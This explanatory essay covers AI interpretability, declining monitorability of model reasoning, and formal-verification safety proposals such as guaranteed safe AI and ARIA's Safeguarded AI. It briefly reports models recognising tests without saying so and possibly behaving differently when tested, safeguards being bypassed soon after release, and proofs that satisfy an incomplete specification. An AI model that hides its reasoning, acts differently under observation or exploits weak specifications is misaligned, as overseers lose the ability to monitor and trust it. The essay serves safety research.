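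Written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

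A hand-written expert system does not have this problem. Adding rules to MYCIN made its traces longer, but the program still recorded every rule it applied.

### Translating internal activity into words

As models write down less of their reasoning, researchers have more need to read the models' internal activity directly. But a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and researchers have become less ambitious about explaining everything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team, which used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

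Translating internal activity into text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about what the numbers represent.

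This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, so two copies of a model could in principle learn wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a person. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training and could, for example, reveal a user's occupation when the conversation only hinted at it. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

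Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its working models, but Lindsey says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team also uses interpretability to find out why a model misbehaved, much as the NTSB used Uber's log in Tempe. The NTSB's investigators could rely on the label "bicycle" as a record of what the software had used to predict the woman's path, but Anthropic's investigators have to confirm a translated description by other means before they can say it explains what the model did.

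## Safety proposals that depend on readable designs

Some AI safety researchers propose building AI systems, or at least the parts that keep them safe, in a form that people can read, so that safety doesn't depend on interpreting trained networks. Critics doubt that such systems would stay readable if they were as capable as large networks.

### Names and random strings

John Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that models built from logic, probabilities or causal diagrams only look easier to interpret than neural networks. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses a diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a shortened version with four nodes, the season affects whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains, and either can make the pavement wet. Here it is with invented probabilities for a summer day:

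| Node | Same node with a random name | Value | What it could stand for instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | X41 | Summer | Season |
| Sprinkler is on | Q07 | 50% | Bedroom is hot |
| It rains | K93 | 20% | Late exercise |
| Pavement is wet | D18 | 60% | Bad night's sleep |

Suppose the pavement gets wet whenever the sprinkler is on or it rains. On a summer day, there is a 50% chance that the sprinkler is on and a 20% chance of rain, and neither affects the other. The chance of a wet pavement is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. If the pavement is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.2/0.6, or about 33%. A program would get the same answers if its nodes were called Q07 and K93. The same calculation could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep, which is close to Wentworth's own alternative.

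The names make the diagram look clear, but they don't affect its calculations. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, so someone checking whether a node called "tree" really tracks trees has the same problem as someone studying an unlabelled neuron. Wentworth adds that people may even be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

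Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built XCON) had made a similar complaint about hand-written programs in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he criticised researchers for calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so assuming what they needed to prove. Such a researcher could "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, a program that records happiness as a state of mind by linking two names. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program works as before, but it no longer seems to be about happiness.

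Hand-written systems have had this problem in practice. GARVAN-ES1, for instance, marked patients as "sick" simply because they were over 70. But Wentworth's definition of interpretability covers only label grounding. Anyone can still trace a result through the renamed diagram, because only Q07 and K93 affect D18 directly. They can also predict that lowering Q07 from 50% to 10% will lower D18 from 60% to 28%. But they can't judge whether 20% is a sensible value for K93 without knowing that K93 stands for rain, so removing the original labels also removes the means of justifying the numbers.

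### Whether a simpler design could be as powerful

Critics of deep learning sometimes call a network's weights "giant inscrutable matrices" and want researchers to look for a more readable design. Some defenders of neural networks reply that an equally powerful readable design probably doesn't exist, and that searching for one distracts from interpreting networks.

The defenders point out that intelligent animals, including distantly related species, all have large numbers of simple connected cells. Programmers spent decades writing specialised software to recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and neural networks overtook it within a few years. The defenders also consider today's networks fairly easy to study compared with the known alternatives. Researchers can copy a network, rerun it and read every weight, whereas in a brain signals arrive at irregular times and even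 one connection can be hard to measure.

Finally, they argue that because people write about almost everything, any program that predicted text as well as a language model would need about as much knowledge, however its designers built it.

The argument from history is fairly weak. Evolution works by small changes and can't start from a plan, and the failure of past programmers doesn't show that nobody will succeed. The argument about subject matter is stronger, because rewriting a network in a readable form doesn't remove its complexity. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on which units are on. If such a network has one layer of 50 units, a decision tree with 50 tests in a row could reproduce it exactly, but the tree might need 2⁵⁰ end points, about a quadrillion, which is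 too many for anyone to survey.

On narrow tasks, though, readable models such as the additive model of pneumonia risk have performed about as well as unreadable ones. The claim that simpler systems can't do the job is therefore more plausible for systems as broad as a language model than for AI in general.

### Replies to Wentworth

One objection in the discussion of Wentworth's post is that structure limits what a system can compute. If researchers found that a neural network worked by calculating probabilities in an enormous Bayesian network, they would consider this a major advance, even if they couldn't say what most of the variables meant. Anyone who builds a system as a Bayesian network knows from the start that it works this way, and has fewer places to look for unexpected computations. Wentworth partly accepted this objection. He also agreed that people can manage more complex systems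 when they design each part to do an expected job, but he still considered this a difference of degree.

Another commenter argued that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning". A person could choose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match, and that network would be readable too. Hand-made symbols have an advantage because their makers can ground them. For example, an engineer can connect the node "sprinkler" to a sensor on the valve, which gives the node a meaning before the program runs. The sensor may fail, but the engineer knows what to check. This becomes impractical in a system that needs a billion labels, and if a training procedure creates most of the nodes, nobody has grounded them.

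A readable design may also need fewer parts. A probabilistic program that does a task with five unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000. But if the program needs a trillion numbers and the network a quadrillion, nobody can read either, even though the ratio is the same.

The blogger gwern proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. A commenter replied with three large programs that people can build and improve even though no one person fully understands any of them: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. These programs are good evidence that a large model of the world can remain workable, but their programmers had established theories, such as the physics of light, to guide much of the work. A model of everything people know would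 have to cover things as different as the usual colour of tyres and which inequality to try in a maths problem. One participant worried that such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the small programs that researchers now use to show that learned code can be readable.

Readable structure is worth having, but it probably won't make a very broad system readable as a whole. The more practical safety proposals try to reduce how much people have to read.

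### Four proposals and what people would have to read

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want computer hardware to refuse any program that lacks a proof of safety. Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed "cognitive emulation" in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed "Scientist AI" with colleagues in 2025. They need different things to be readable:

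| Proposal | What must be readable | Who has to read it | How large it could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | The safety specification and, ideally, the world model | Specialists in the subject, with the public involved in setting acceptable risks | From one machine's controls to everything the AI might affect |
| Provably safe systems | The specification and the program that checks proofs | People who write and approve the specification | A few hundred lines for the checker; from one access rule to many laws for the specification |
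| Cognitive emulation | The steps of the system's reasoning and the limits of each part | Its builders and operators | All the reasoning of a system about as capable as a person |
| Scientist AI | The theories behind an answer and the definition of harm | Scientists and people who rely on its answers | Potentially as large as science |

In guaranteed safe AI, the world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This evidence may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI system itself can be an unreadable network.

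Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which has no explicit model, to level 5, which needs none because the specification holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can read. At level 3, human specialists audit the whole model, which AI may have helped write. Level 4 requires a proof that the model agrees with the basic laws of physics. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft and self-driving car controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that people will often need AI to write the model for systems that interact with the economy or human users.

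They doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose that the model cover everything a person might do, instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. For a car, the model might be a rule that anyone near the road can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. This is easy to read, and Uber's car would not have had to predict which way the woman in Tempe was going. But it makes driving very cautious. At 45 mph, that car covered its stopping distance in 2.1 seconds, and a person can walk about 4 metres in that time. The car would therefore have to slow down for almost anyone standing within 4 metres of its lane.

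The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a system is provably safe within the model for *n* steps, it should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Graphics chips, drones and machines that synthesise DNA would check the proof before they did anything. AI could write the code and the proof but would not be allowed to write the checker, and people would keep control of the specification. One existing checker is 300 lines of Python, so a programmer can easily read all of it.

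Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. A network would learn a skill, and AI would then convert what the network learned into ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance because, although networks are especially good for learning, other programs can run the finished algorithm just as efficiently. The conversion step is doubtful, since even Anthropic's circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts and didn't produce a complete replacement program.

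They also argue that if there is no proof that a computer has a safety property, there must be some way to violate that property, which a sufficiently capable AI might find. This is reasonable for a fully specified machine with a finite number of states, although a proof may exist but be too long to find. But the argument doesn't show that the specification describes the real machine or covers every harm people care about.

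Conjecture's proposal relies less on proof. Its builders would combine parts with limited abilities, some of which could be language models, instead of training one large network end to end. The system would then solve problems in roughly the steps a person would take. Restricting what the parts can pass to one another could rule out some failures and make others easier to find. But the physicians behind MYCIN often could not explain the rules they followed, so builders can't get a reliable description of human reasoning just by asking people. Readable links between stages also don't prevent the stages from combining badly, as happened in Uber's system.

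Bengio's Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. In 2025 he launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. One use would be to check an AI agent's proposed actions and block dangerous ones. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, describe an earlier version of the approach, in which a neural network learns to sample theories *T* in proportion to how probable they are given the data *D*. The probability of harm from an action then takes every theory into account:

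P(harm) = Σ P(harm | action, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm from a new drug, while another has a probability of 10% and implies a 20% chance. The overall chance of harm is 0.09% plus 2%, or about 2.1%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the drug, even though the more probable theory implies that it is safe enough.

A scientist could learn a lot from the second theory and might think of an experiment to test it. To make theories easier to inspect, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring those that AI can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. But such a translation can preserve information without being clear to a person, as can Anthropic's descriptions of a model's internal activity. A neural network would also estimate the probabilities, so people could read a theory without being able to check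 how much weight it deserved.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal proof reduces the amount people have to read because a small program can check every step. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences to search. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that dividing a proof into separate goals makes the search much easier. Two independent halves of 20 steps each have only about 2.1 million possibilities in total. In 2023 they predicted that AI would soon be able to do much of this work, and AI has since become very good at finding proofs.

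However, a proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a sorting program and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the AI can supply a valid proof that it does. The specification also needs to say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Someone might notice this omission by reading the specification, but not by reading the proof.

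Something similar but much subtler happened in 2026, when OpenAI used AI to prove the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. This meant showing that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is partly in ordinary mathematical language and partly in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* ("Under pressure from mathematicians, the physicists responsible for checking the secret proof"), puts the ordinary-language version at 1,147 pages.

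A committee of five experts examined the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In a statement on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were checking that the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

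The formal theorem was slightly too weak at first, because it didn't establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Lean could not have detected this weakness, because a correct proof of a weaker theorem is still correct. Only people who knew what Yang–Mills theory was supposed to be could see it.

Readers still have much less to check, because a theorem and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. Once experts have checked a definition, other people can reuse it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that subject experts guide the construction and maintenance of reusable formal libraries.

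### Why harm is harder to define than a theory

The Yang–Mills committee could compare OpenAI's definitions with standard ones, but harm has no standard definition. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a reliable specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

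Proposed specifications range from hand-written rules for a few properties to an account of everything humans might want in every context. Engineers already write the simpler kind, such as a requirement that a drone stay within a safe region. One intermediate option is to write a specification in logic but use neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person". The logical part is readable, but its meaning depends on a network that may be wrong.

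Uber's system never labelled the woman in the Tempe crash a "pedestrian", so the crash would not have contradicted a proof that the car would never hit an object with that label. A better specification would refer to the actual person in the road, but then the proof would need assumptions about how well the sensors and the labelling software detect people. Researchers would have to test those assumptions on the road or in a simulator.

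The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects more broadly that even a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also suspects that any AI system simple enough to prove safe in advance would need an infeasible amount of computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to the point about physics. Current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. But they acknowledge that even perfect laws of physics would not show whether a molecule was toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on the details of human cells.

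The amount of reading is a more practical obstacle. At one statement a minute, an auditor would need about 250 working years to read Cyc's roughly 30 million statements. A large team could do this, but would then have to work out how the statements combine. XCON's maintainers found that difficult with only a few thousand rules. A world model for a power station can be much smaller because engineers know which variables matter and can limit what enters the system, but nobody can isolate a society in this way.

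Defenders of these proposals can fairly answer that the alternatives also have serious problems. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing cannot cover every input, and an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. Every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a written world model at least lets people see and dispute its assumptions.

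Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guard against them. This argument is less convincing, because the AI system's own model could be accurate but still be an unreadable network that people could not easily turn into something specialists could audit.

### From general guarantees to verified software

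The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple led the programme, which began in 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for using powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs.

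In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. Dalrymple said general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities without a specialised team. He thought it more likely than not that he would have rejected every applicant for the funding. The programme would instead focus on tools for writing, checking and auditing mathematical models and proofs.

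His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A firewall is a sensible choice because it operates mostly inside computers, so its specification can describe which messages may pass without describing human behaviour. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications were likely to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

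By May 2026 Nora Ammann had taken over as programme director. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI and is due to end in late 2027.

Verified software has a good record on a smaller scale. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the work needed to prove a system correct has usually grown quickly with its size. ARIA hopes AI can now do most of that work.

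Ammann also wants to verify systems that contain neural networks, sometimes without reading the networks. One method uses a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but relatively easy to check. Suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a chemical tank, and *x* is the difference from the target. If someone can prove that each action at least halves the difference, then *x*² falls to a quarter or less of its previous value at every step, so the temperature approaches the target. Nobody has to know how the network chooses its actions. Engineers still have to confirm that *x* reflects the real temperature and that the tank behaves as the model assumes.

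Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the proof work, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions, see examples of what a specification permits, and notice when a running system's surroundings no longer match its world model. It is also funding research on how people who disagree about acceptable risks could agree on a specification. Ammann suggests that researchers may need to check scientific models of subjects such as climate and epidemics for consistency rather than correctness.

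The programme still depends partly on the AI systems that write the proofs. A checker can reject an invalid proof from an untrustworthy model, but the same model may also help write the specification, and the checker would not catch a subtle omission there. Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
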